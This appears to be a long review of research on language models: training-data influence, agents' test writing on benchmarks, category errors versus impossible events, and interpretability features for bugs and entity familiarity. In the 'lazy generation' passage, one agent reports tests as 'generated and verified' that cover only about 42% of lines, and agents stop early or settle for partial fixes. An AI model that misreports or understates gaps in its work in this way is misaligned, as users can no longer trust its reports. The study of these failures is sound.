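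When a document appears in training may also matter. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each example moved a model towards its final weights. Across 18 configurations of Pythia models, literature had more influence early in training, and science and technology had more later. The measure needs no test question, so it can't show which documents led to a particular kind of reply.

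### Does the method find the right documents?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on cases where they knew which text should matter. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They then kept the test items that only the first model got right. A good method should rank the removed sentences highly for those items.

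The properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and four grammatical patterns. For one pattern, a model should assign a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

On average, the methods scored sentences with the property higher than others, but the top of the ranking was less reliable. At 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search scored 100% on words like "himself", which are easy to look up.

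Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France. A high influence score is therefore a reasonable sign that a document is relevant, but not that it contains the fact or pattern.

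For "himself" and for words like "anymore", the ranking worked poorly unless the researchers subtracted each document's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. Ruis and colleagues did not do this, so some of their top documents may have been influential for reasons unrelated to the procedure.

Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, with one training run per setting, and chose properties that seemed to depend on specific examples. An ability built from many kinds of text would be harder to trace. Influence functions also estimate the effect of one document at a time. If the warning that a mocked test proves little appears in a thousand reviews, removing any one of them may have no effect, even if the model could stop raising the objection once all of them were removed.

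### Tracing an objection to its sources

None of these studies traced a test recommendation or a corrected premise to training documents, and there may be no study yet that does so for test recommendations. Such a study would need a model that has an openly available training corpus and reliably objects to messages like the developer's. It would also need pairs of replies to the same message, such as "Test against the real service before you pick a day" and "Ship on Thursday", so that researchers could rank documents by the difference in their influence on the two replies. A second version of the message, in which the tests did use the real payment service, would help separate documents that support the objection from those that are merely about testing.

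The researchers would then have to retrain the model twice, once without the highest-ranked group of documents and once without a random group of the same size. Deciding which documents belong in the first group is difficult because models may also learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the pattern from related phrases. However, in an experiment by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. If indirect evidence is enough, a model could learn to object to mocked tests from referee reports and arguments about broken thermometers, which a search for the word "mock" would not find.

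The search would also have to include fine-tuning examples and the worked reasoning that developers add in mid-training. Retraining is also expensive, and the models that Sindlinger and colleagues could afford to retrain are far too small to give useful advice about a checkout system. Adding or removing documents during a late training stage would be cheaper, but it would miss what the model had already learned.

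The result could still show whether the model had copied an answer or learned a procedure. Suppose researchers removed all discussions of mocked services from the training text but kept objections to weak evidence in other fields. If the retrained model still produced an objection to the developer's plan, it would have learned something more general than a stock reply about mocks. If it didn't, those discussions were necessary, though perhaps only because they explained what a mock is. To rule that out, the researchers would have to keep some plain descriptions of mocks in the training text.

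## Why do models propose tests, and are the tests any good?

When a model tells the shop's developer to run an end-to-end test before choosing a day, the advice fits the situation, but it is weak evidence that the model took the mock into account. The same advice would fit almost any message about software that is about to ship.

The model could be suggesting a test because replies about releases often recommend more testing, a pattern it can continue without using the details. It could also have worked out that no test has covered the link between the shop's code and the payment service. Or post-training may have rewarded replies that propose tests.

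Habit and inference make different predictions about what happens when the message changes:

| Change to the developer's message | If the advice is a habit | If the advice is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The tests call the real payment service | Same advice | No such advice, or a test of some other gap |
| The tests use the real payment service but mock the stock database | Same advice | A test with the real database |
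| "Mocked" becomes "replaced by an object that approves everything" | The advice may disappear along with the familiar word | Same advice |

A single reply wouldn't settle the matter. Even if the tests call the real service, they may use its test mode, and a careful programmer might still want to make one small purchase in production. Researchers would have to compare how often the advice appears across many replies to each version.

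Reward is harder to isolate because it can strengthen either of the other two. It would reinforce a habit if raters like any mention of testing, or an inference if they check whether the test addresses the developer's problem. If reward is the explanation, the same model should behave differently before and after post-training, and changing the message can't reveal that difference.

### Do the tests follow the details?

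Nobody seems to have published this comparison for advice about testing. The closest evidence is on tests that models write for a given program. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs. They then edited the programs and asked for new tests in a fresh session. Some edits changed what the program did, for instance by making a loop stop one step early. Others changed only how the code looked, for instance by adding an empty "else" branch or a misleading variable name.

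GPT-5.2 was asked to write tests that pass on the code as given. One program counted the distinct strings in its input until an edit made it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10, but the edited program printed 9.

Haroon and colleagues used only programs for which a model's original tests had all passed. The new tests had an average pass rate of 66.5% after edits that changed a program's behaviour and 78.9% after edits that left it unchanged. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on programs with changed behaviour, 23,737 ran the edited code and passed on the original program. They conclude that the models rely heavily on surface patterns and on programs they saw in training.

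The results don't fully support that conclusion. A loop that skips the last string looks like a bug, and a model could infer the intended behaviour from the rest of the program without remembering the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had to attempt 2,155 Python programs to get enough complete successes, so it would probably have failed on some of the selected programs at a second attempt even without an edit. The study does show that models often write tests for the program they expect and miss a small change in the one they were given. In the same way, a model could recognise the usual problem with mocks and give the usual advice when the details no longer call for it.

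Models also often use mocks in the tests they write. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Coding agents, which are language models that repeatedly run commands and edit files to complete a task, added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

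This suggests that an agent can create the developer's situation as well as warn about it. It doesn't prove that agents use too many mocks, because they may work on different parts of a project, and some of the other commits probably contain AI-written code that nobody labelled. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers put guidance on mocking in the configuration files that agents read, which would make the behaviour depend on an explicit instruction.

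### How often do agents write tests?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents' own testing. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and has to write a fix, which the benchmark checks with its own tests. All the agents used the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model run commands and read the results.

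The researchers first analysed 3,000 published runs, one per issue for each of six models:

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file, yet it resolved almost as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5. The rate of test writing differed much less between resolved and unresolved issues within each model than it did between these two models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote tests for 84.9% of the issues it resolved and 79.7% of those it didn't. When agents did write test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to resolve and 4.82 times on issues they resolved. An agent that is stuck on a hard issue has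 more reason to keep running its tests, so this doesn't mean testing did harm.

Many of these files were hardly tests in the usual sense. A test normally contains assertions, which compare a result with an expected value and report a failure if they differ, whereas a print statement only displays the result. Chen and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that printed values from the running program in the files of the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse. The agents apparently used the files largely to find out what the code did. This is useful when debugging, but it leaves few checks that would catch the same fault later.

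The researchers then ran four of the models again on all 500 issues with altered prompts, which gave another 2,000 runs. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any:

| Model and instruction | Tasks where the agent switched as asked | Issues resolved, before and after | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) | Change in input tokens |
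|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it resolved 27 new issues and lost 27 others. Agents may still resolve fewer issues when they stop writing tests, since the intervals include losses of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Agents in every group could also run the project's existing tests or type a quick check at the command line, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general. Each condition had only one run per issue, and some of the original runs used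 a different release of mini-SWE-agent.

### What the agents' habits reveal

With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 478 of the 500 issues, up from 12. It could already write them but rarely did so by default. The rate in the first table therefore measures the model's tendency to write tests and is only weak evidence of its ability to write them.

All six models have presumably seen much of the same public code, so habits learned from that code can't easily explain a range from 2.4% to 98.6%. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, but companies disclose too little about pretraining or post-training to confirm this. If new test files make little difference to success, training that rewards only success would do little to encourage or discourage writing them, and each model could settle into a different habit. This is a conjecture that the study wasn't designed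 to test.

The default prompt includes the sentence "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", so even the original runs don't show what agents do unprompted. All six models have also been through post-training. And writing a test file while fixing a bug differs from advising a person to run a test, especially when that person has asked only about a date.

A study of base models would help most here, but research on test generation has mostly used other models. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) surveys 178 publications, of which 164 relied on or mainly evaluated prompting and only five involved pre-training or continued pre-training. When *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2024) compared fine-tuning with prompting, it prompted instruction-tuned versions of the open models, meaning versions fine-tuned to follow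 requests.

*FuzzAug* (2024) comes closer. It fine-tuned the code model CodeLlama on test data, and the resulting model beat the instruction-tuned CodeLlama on all four of the paper's measures. This suggests that general training in following instructions is not necessary for writing good tests, but the fine-tuned model is no longer a base model either. Rao and colleagues trained a model on code files followed by their tests. Their work shows that next-token prediction can teach a model to write a test when a test file is the natural next document, but not that a base model would recommend a test in a reply about release dates.

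### Tests that reproduce a known bug

A test can be bad because it fails on correct software or because it passes on faulty software. The 2024 benchmark SWT-Bench checks for both. A model receives a bug report and the faulty code and must write a test that reproduces the bug. The test counts as a success only if it fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix, as *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains. *DPIAgent* (2026) lists 276 issues in the benchmark's Lite version and 433 in its Verified version. A similar benchmark, TDD-Bench Verified, has 449 issues. Its makers started with 500 and removed those whose own tests didn't meet the standard, according to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025). Both benchmarks cover only Python.

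Some failures on SWT-Bench are mechanical. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) includes cases where the tool produced a task list instead of a test, or pointed to a file that didn't exist. Others come from misreading the bug report, as when a test left out a database migration that the bug depended on.

Even a test that meets the standard may help less than expected. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that a tool called AssertFlip produced valid tests for 70% of the issues, but an agent that used these tests as targets for its fixes resolved only two more issues than it did without them. In one case, the same fault affected two pages through separate pieces of code. The agent could stop at a partial fix because the test passed, much as the developer at the shop trusts tests that never reached the payment service. This fits the small effects that Chen and colleagues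 found and gives a reason for them.

These benchmarks also give the model a large hint by including a report that something is broken. In the checkout message, nobody has noticed a fault, so the model has to work out what might go wrong.

### Do agents avoid the hard parts?

*SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) uses the term "lazy generation" for agents stopping early and avoiding complex code. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini CLI agent was told to test a Java class as fully as possible. It reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests, but the tests ran only about 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches (the possible outcomes of the program's conditions).

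Their measurements are good evidence for the claim about stopping early. On 80 complex Java classes, one attempt by Gemini CLI covered 43.8% of branches on average. Simply asking it to continue, for eight rounds in all, raised this to 70.2%, so the agent had stopped long before it ran out of things it could test. SCATE adds a supervising program that checks the coverage after each round and decides whether to continue as before, give the agent an analysis of the untested paths, or stop. With it, coverage reached 74.7%. The paper's headline gain of 30.9 points is over a single attempt, and the gain over eight plain rounds is 4.5 points.

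The evidence that agents deliberately skip complex code is weaker. Gu and colleagues cite another paper for this claim, and low coverage of complicated classes could also mean that the agent tried to test them and failed. The problem also depends on the agent, since Claude Code covered 79.0% of branches on its first attempt. Both agents ran on small, cheap models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), so the figures don't describe the strongest systems.

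### Valid but weak

The most recent evidence on strong models comes from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026). It gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 command-line programs, without the programs themselves, and asked for a complete set of tests for each. To measure how strong the tests were, the researchers prepared about 74 faulty versions of each program, each breaking one requirement in the specification.

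| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Planted faults the tests catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Nearly all the tests from the better models are correct, but even the best set misses almost half of the faults. Misunderstanding the specification is not the main reason for the misses. When the same models wrote the programs from the same specifications, the best programs passed over 90% of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

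Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contain, which explains some of its misses. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly as many as the reference sets and still missed 44.5% of the faults, so the choice of tests also matters. One specification stated that a search command accepts several files, but the faulty version ignored every file after the first. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with one and missed it. In another case, the program was supposed to produce a script for a command shell called Elvish but produced one for a different shell. Opus checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so its test passed.

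The reference tests catch every planted fault because the researchers discarded any fault that its target test missed. A score therefore measures how well an agent's tests match the coverage of the reference tests. The planted faults also may not resemble those that programmers make. In addition, the specifications were unusually complete. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the faults when working from the researchers' specifications and only 4.0% when working from the official documents. Agents may do considerably worse in ordinary projects, where nobody has written down every requirement.

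### End-to-end tests

The tests in *TestSuiteBench* run a whole program, which makes them close to end-to-end tests. However, Egashira and colleagues removed any test that needed the internet, so none covers a connection to an outside service like the one in the checkout example.

Research on end-to-end tests for websites is less mature. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) found 28 articles on high-level test generation among the 130 it reviewed, but no well-established benchmark. In much of this work, a person has already decided what to test. *GenIA-E2ETest* (Júnior and Valverde-Rebaza, 2025) turned plain-language descriptions of a user's path into test scripts for two web applications. On average, people had to change about 10% of a script by hand. This shows that a model can turn a proposed test into code, but not that it can propose one. In *Automated Web Application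 Testing* (2025), models planned routes through ten websites from a map of their pages. GPT-4o wrote some of these plans and also graded them, which makes the grades hard to trust.

*WebTestBench* (2026) requires a model to choose the tests. One agent reads the instruction used to build a web application and writes a checklist of things to test. Another agent then works through the checklist, clicking and typing as a user would, and reports whether each item works. The checklist can be wrong in ways that a recommendation to "run an end-to-end test" can't, because it specifies particular actions and results.

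That difference matters for the checkout. Suppose the shop's code sends dollars where the payment service expects cents, as in the incident report. An end-to-end test that buys something for 20 dollars and checks only that the order arrives would pass, even though the customer paid only 20 cents. To catch the fault, the model would have to propose a test with a price such as 19.99, which the service would reject, or tell the developer to check how much the customer paid.

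## How does a model tell a category error from an unlikely event?

Almost no text mentions baking a cake inside a freezer or inside a sigh. A freezer is too cold to bake anything, while a sigh isn't the kind of thing that has an inside. If a model is trained only to predict text, and that text contains neither idea, it isn't obvious how the model could learn this difference, or how it could tell either idea from an event that is merely rare.

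### Four places to bake a cake

The example comes from a 2025 study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. They wrote 70 items of this kind, in which changing a few words makes an ordinary event unusual, impossible or nonsensical. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used the same sentences and defined the categories like this:

| Someone baked a cake inside | Category | Meaning |
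|---|---|---|
| an oven | Probable | Possible and commonplace |
| an airfryer | Improbable | Possible but not commonplace |
| a freezer | Impossible | Violates a law of nature |
| a sigh | Inconceivable | Can't be assessed in any possible world |

Baking a cake inside a sigh is a category error because "inside" requires something with an interior. Linguists call the requirements that words place on the words they combine with selectional restrictions. "Buy" requires a buyer who can act, so "The laptop bought the teacher" is also a category error. A freezer could bake a cake if physics were different, but no change to physics would let a cake tin fit inside a sigh. The other boundaries are less firm; for example, plenty of people now bake cakes in airfryers.

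Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked 149 people to classify descriptions of events, and they readily separated the impossible ones from the inconceivable ones. But people's ratings of how likely the events were did not separate the two groups, so people must use something other than likelihood to tell them apart. Language models' probabilities did separate the groups, and the models gave inconceivable sentences the lowest probabilities.

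Frequency alone doesn't explain this. Lepori and colleagues describe the sentences in all four categories as about equally frequent in text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman instead counted the sentences' endings and found that the inconceivable ones were more frequent. On either account, counting alone would give no basis for rating the freezer above the sigh.

### What absent sentences leave behind

A model can assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen because it builds that probability from patterns in other sentences. Text often mentions food inside freezers, ovens and boxes. The word "sigh" appears after "let out a" or "with a", and almost never as a container. A model that has learned these patterns might give "freezer" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and "sigh" 10⁻⁸ after "baked a cake inside a" (invented numbers), even though neither completed phrase appears in its training text.

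This explanation works well for category errors, because a selectional restriction is a regularity about which words go together, and millions of ordinary sentences follow it. It works less well for the freezer and the airfryer. Both are kitchen appliances that hold food, and the difference that matters is temperature, so a model needs something closer to the fact that cold doesn't bake food. Category errors should therefore be easier to learn to recognize than physical impossibilities.

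### When a related word wins

Kauf et al. (2023) found that the probabilities models gave to sentences also depended on surface features, not just on how plausible the events were. The scores stayed fairly consistent when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less so when synonyms replaced its words. The models were also better at separating possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones.

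In those comparisons, the best sentence always described a typical event, so a model could succeed by giving typical events a higher probability. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They took sentences from an earlier experiment on human readers, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", with five possible endings. "Doctor" is typical. "Patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, while "medication" and "stamp" can't discover anything. Unlike "guest", "medication" is closely related to the rest of the sentence.

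Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, on 154 English sentence pairs per comparison. A model passed a pair if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. They use "impossible" for what the table above calls inconceivable. Models were less accurate at telling typical events from impossible ones when the word that made the event impossible was related to its context, and the same happened on 57 Mandarin pairs.

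In the hardest comparison, the possible word was unrelated to the context and the impossible word was related to it. Every model scored at or below chance. For example, models tended to assign a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Larger models did no better, and often did worse than smaller models in the same family.

Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that models may rely on typicality and relatedness instead of knowledge of the world. The preference makes some sense for a system trained to predict text, because related words are usually good guesses and few documents about parking tickets mention explorers. The result is strong evidence against using sentence probability to test whether an event could happen. It's weaker evidence about what the network represents internally, because a network could represent the fact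 that a brake can't issue tickets and still give "brake" a higher probability than "explorer".

### Reading a direction instead of a probability

Lepori and colleagues looked for that information in the network's internal vectors. To find the difference between probable and impossible events, they gave a model pairs such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using fire". At one layer, they recorded the vector r at the full stop of each sentence and averaged the differences over n pairs:

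v = (1/n) × Σ (r_probable − r_impossible)

They call v a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiply each sentence's vector by v, entry by entry, and add up the products. They label the sentence with the larger total as the probable one.

Suppose vectors have only two entries and three pairs give differences of (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0). Their average is (2, 0). If the sentences of a new pair have the vectors (0.5, 3) and (−1, 4), their totals are 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1 and −1 × 2 + 4 × 0 = −2, so the method picks the first sentence. The second entry has no influence because its differences cancel out in the average.

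The researchers used the sentences of Hu, Sosa and Ullman to compute a separate vector for each pair of categories. They chose the layer by cross-validation, computing the vector from four fifths of the sentence pairs and checking it on the rest. Then they applied the vectors to three other sets of sentences. One contained biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. The other two contained category errors involving animacy, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The category errors in the original sentences involved abstract things such as sighs.

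They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In the five with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper plots the accuracies without printing their values. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for telling improbable events from impossible ones, which are among the hardest to separate. Guessing would give 50%.

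Two sets of difficult pairs are more informative than the average. In the first, both sentences contain the same words in a different order ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), so recognising odd words doesn't help. Both the vectors and sentence probability did well on these. The second set, from the same human experiment that Michaelov and colleagues used, includes scientific research funded by "the traveler" or by "the microscope". Sentence probability systematically favoured the impossible event because of the related word, such as "microscope", while the vectors still picked out the possible event.

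However, none of the three new sets contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so the distinction between them was tested only on held-out sentences from the set that the vector came from. The inconceivable sentences in that set use abstract words such as "sigh" and "yesterday", so a vector that only detected such words could score well.

Lepori and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this. They compared the vectors with people's ratings of 2,000 varied sentences, and the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings physical objects or places to mind. They suggest that impossible events may differ from inconceivable ones in that people can imagine them. A simpler reading is that sentences about sighs mention fewer objects. That doesn't explain the laptop and teacher results, but those test a different vector, the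 one for probable against inconceivable events.

### Why the direction can be more reliable

A sentence's log-probability adds up every influence on the choice of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "brake" gains 3 nats over "explorer" because it is related to cars, and loses 2 nats because brakes can't issue tickets. "Brake" is then 1 nat ahead, or about 2.7 times as probable, and the total alone doesn't show that the network lowered its probability because of the category error.

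A difference vector can separate the two influences because it is an average over many pairs. If relatedness favours the possible word in some pairs and the impossible word in others, its effect tends to cancel, while consistent differences between the categories remain. The method's weakness is that any accidental difference shared by all the pairs remains too.

Timing may also matter. A model assigns a probability to "brake" before it processes that word, but it computes the vector at the full stop after the whole sentence, when it can combine "brake" with everything before it. Recognising nonsense at that point can help the model predict what follows, because a nonsensical sentence may belong to a fairy tale or a joke, or may precede a correction. Training could therefore produce a feature that detects nonsense, though nobody has shown that the feature arises this way.

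Some examples from Gemma 2 9B show how different the two sources of information are. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts what share of people will call an event possible, leaving out each event while predicting it:

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
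| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Five hours without sleep | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability barely change, and are slightly higher for five years without sleep than for five hours. The predictions from the vectors are much closer to people's answers, including the split over five days, although they are too high for five years. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also did better than the alternatives across three full sets of human answers.

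### Category errors come first

OLMo 2 7B has saved checkpoints from throughout its training, which show when each distinction appeared. Vectors that separate inconceivable sentences from the rest worked first. Vectors separating probable from impossible sentences worked next, followed by those separating probable from improbable, and finally those separating improbable from impossible. The distinctions also appeared in this order as model size increased, and from early layers to late ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found this pattern in sentence probabilities during training.

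The order fits the idea that category errors are mostly a matter of which words go together. It also fits Zhao's analysis, in which a model learns strong, coarse patterns before fine ones. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, but they may not learn the distinction the way models do.

In the six models with fewer than 2 billion weights, the vectors were less accurate than in the larger models, and they were worse than probability at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in these smaller models reliably covers category errors about both abstractness and animacy. The apparent threshold at 2 billion weights calls for some caution, because four of the six are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and their age and training text could account for part of the gap.

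In contrast, Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that sentence probabilities improved little or not at all with model size, as did Michaelov and colleagues. Both findings can be true if larger models represent the categories more clearly but still weigh them against relatedness when they predict the next word.

### Does the model use the direction?

A vector that classifies sentences well may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the openings of 30 sentences to continue. As the models wrote, the researchers added a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, at every position in one layer. They then measured how improbable the new text was under the unmodified model. The text was least improbable without any vector, and grew more improbable with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors, in that order.

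This is the expected order, but any strong disturbance would probably make the text less predictable. The experiment compared the interventions with no intervention, rather than with an unrelated vector of the same length. The vectors for more distant categories may also be longer, which would make them disturb the network more regardless of what they represent.

The continuations are mixed. After "Someone protected the garden with a", the impossible vector led Gemma to write "cloud" and "new song", much as intended. After "Someone fixed the car with a", the inconceivable vector produced "smile" and "team", but people do fix cars with a smile, so that isn't a category error. With the same kind of vector, Llama wrote that someone hit a ball with a "bat". Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It suggests that the directions can influence what a model writes, but not that a model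 uses them when it judges a user's claim. Replacing "spider" with "ant" was a better test of whether a model uses a representation, because it changed a specific answer in a predictable way.

### From a sentence to an argument

Suppose the developer at the online shop writes, "Our tests cover 90% of the code, so checkout will work for 90% of our customers." Every noun fits its verb, but the sentence treats a share of the code as if it were a share of the customers. To spot this, a model would have to keep track of what each percentage measures and recognise that the "so" connecting them isn't justified. A vector that detects "sigh" in the place of "oven" doesn't perform either step.

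The classification method also has an easier task than a model in conversation, because it usually compares two nearly identical sentences, one of which is known to be worse. A user's message comes without a second version to compare, and most messages contain no category error. The model would need a threshold for objecting, and it would have to allow for figures of speech. For example, programmers routinely write that a server complained or a process died, and they don't want those phrases corrected.

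Context can also turn an acceptable sentence into a category error. In Saba's example, a newspaper fires its editor, but the newspaper is a wet sheet of paper. A classifier trained on isolated sentences doesn't show whether a model will track such a shift.

No published study seems to apply modal difference vectors to conceptual confusions in whole arguments. The logical fallacies task that Wei and colleagues discuss is closer in subject, but it has the model look for a fallacy and doesn't examine the model's internal vectors. A researcher could write pairs of short arguments that use the same vocabulary, only one of which confuses categories. If a vector computed from the cake and sigh examples separated those pairs, the two abilities would have something in common inside the network. If it failed, a vector computed from the arguments themselves might still work, which would suggest that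 a model can represent the confusion, but separately from the simpler errors. Neither result would show that the model will point out the confusion to the user, just as a model that encodes a false presupposition may not correct it.

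## How does a model notice a mistake or a false premise, and why does it often say nothing?

Three things have to happen for the model to raise an objection with the developer at the online shop. It has to register the flaw, meaning that its internal vectors differ depending on whether the evidence supports the claim. That difference has to affect the answer, and the reply has to state the problem. A model can do some of these without the others. For instance, it might recommend Tuesday because that leaves more of the week to fix problems. The weak tests would then have influenced the answer, but the developer would still believe that checkout works.

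A bad reply doesn't show which of these went wrong, so some researchers have looked inside the network.

### A feature for errors in code

Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's middle-layer vectors into about a million features. The error feature became active at a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It also responded to similar bugs in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

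The researchers then changed the feature's value while the model continued a piece of code. When they amplified it on correct code, the model wrote an error message for an error that didn't exist. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one case it rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

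The feature therefore affects what the model writes. Next-token prediction could have produced it, because error messages often follow bugs in records of programming sessions. Post-training may also have shaped it, since Claude 3 Sonnet wasn't a base model. Predicting an error message is different from telling a person that their reasoning is wrong.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of error, and they don't claim that the bug feature covers them all. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the bug feature in particular but warns against naming features after their strongest examples. According to the post, the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

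A feature that responds to errors may also be a poor detector of them. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict, just before the model writes a program, whether the program will fail its tests. Their best error feature flagged 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged did fail. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.82, but flagging every program would give the same score if about 70% of them failed. A better measure is the chance that the feature has a higher value for a failing program than for a passing one. This was only about 0.6, and guessing gives 0.5.

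### When the name is familiar

Another mechanism affects whether a model responds that it can't answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question names a familiar person or thing, "known entity" features suppress this group, and the model answers. The researchers suggest that models often make up facts because this suppression happens when it shouldn't, for example when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't.

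*Do I Know This Entity?* describes similar directions in other models. Steering along them made a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent attributes for unfamiliar ones. In a small experiment in the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, adding the features for Michael Jordan at double strength to the invented name Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the model's top prediction.

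However, familiarity is a poor test of whether a premise is true. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" Einstein never won that prize, but he and the prize are both well known, so the known-entity features would probably allow an answer. The same may be true of the developer's message, in which every term is familiar and only the conclusion is unjustified.

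### A sum that arrives too late for the check

A model can miss a mistake even when it can work out the right answer. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion weights) simple word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples.", and asked them to judge whether each solution was valid.

When the researchers changed only one of the two results, so that the equation gave 16 but Jane still had 13 apples, the models often caught the error. Average accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 99% for a version of that model trained for mathematics. When both results said 16, all four models had trouble finding the error, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell to 12%. Yet every model always gave the correct sum when it only had to complete the equation.

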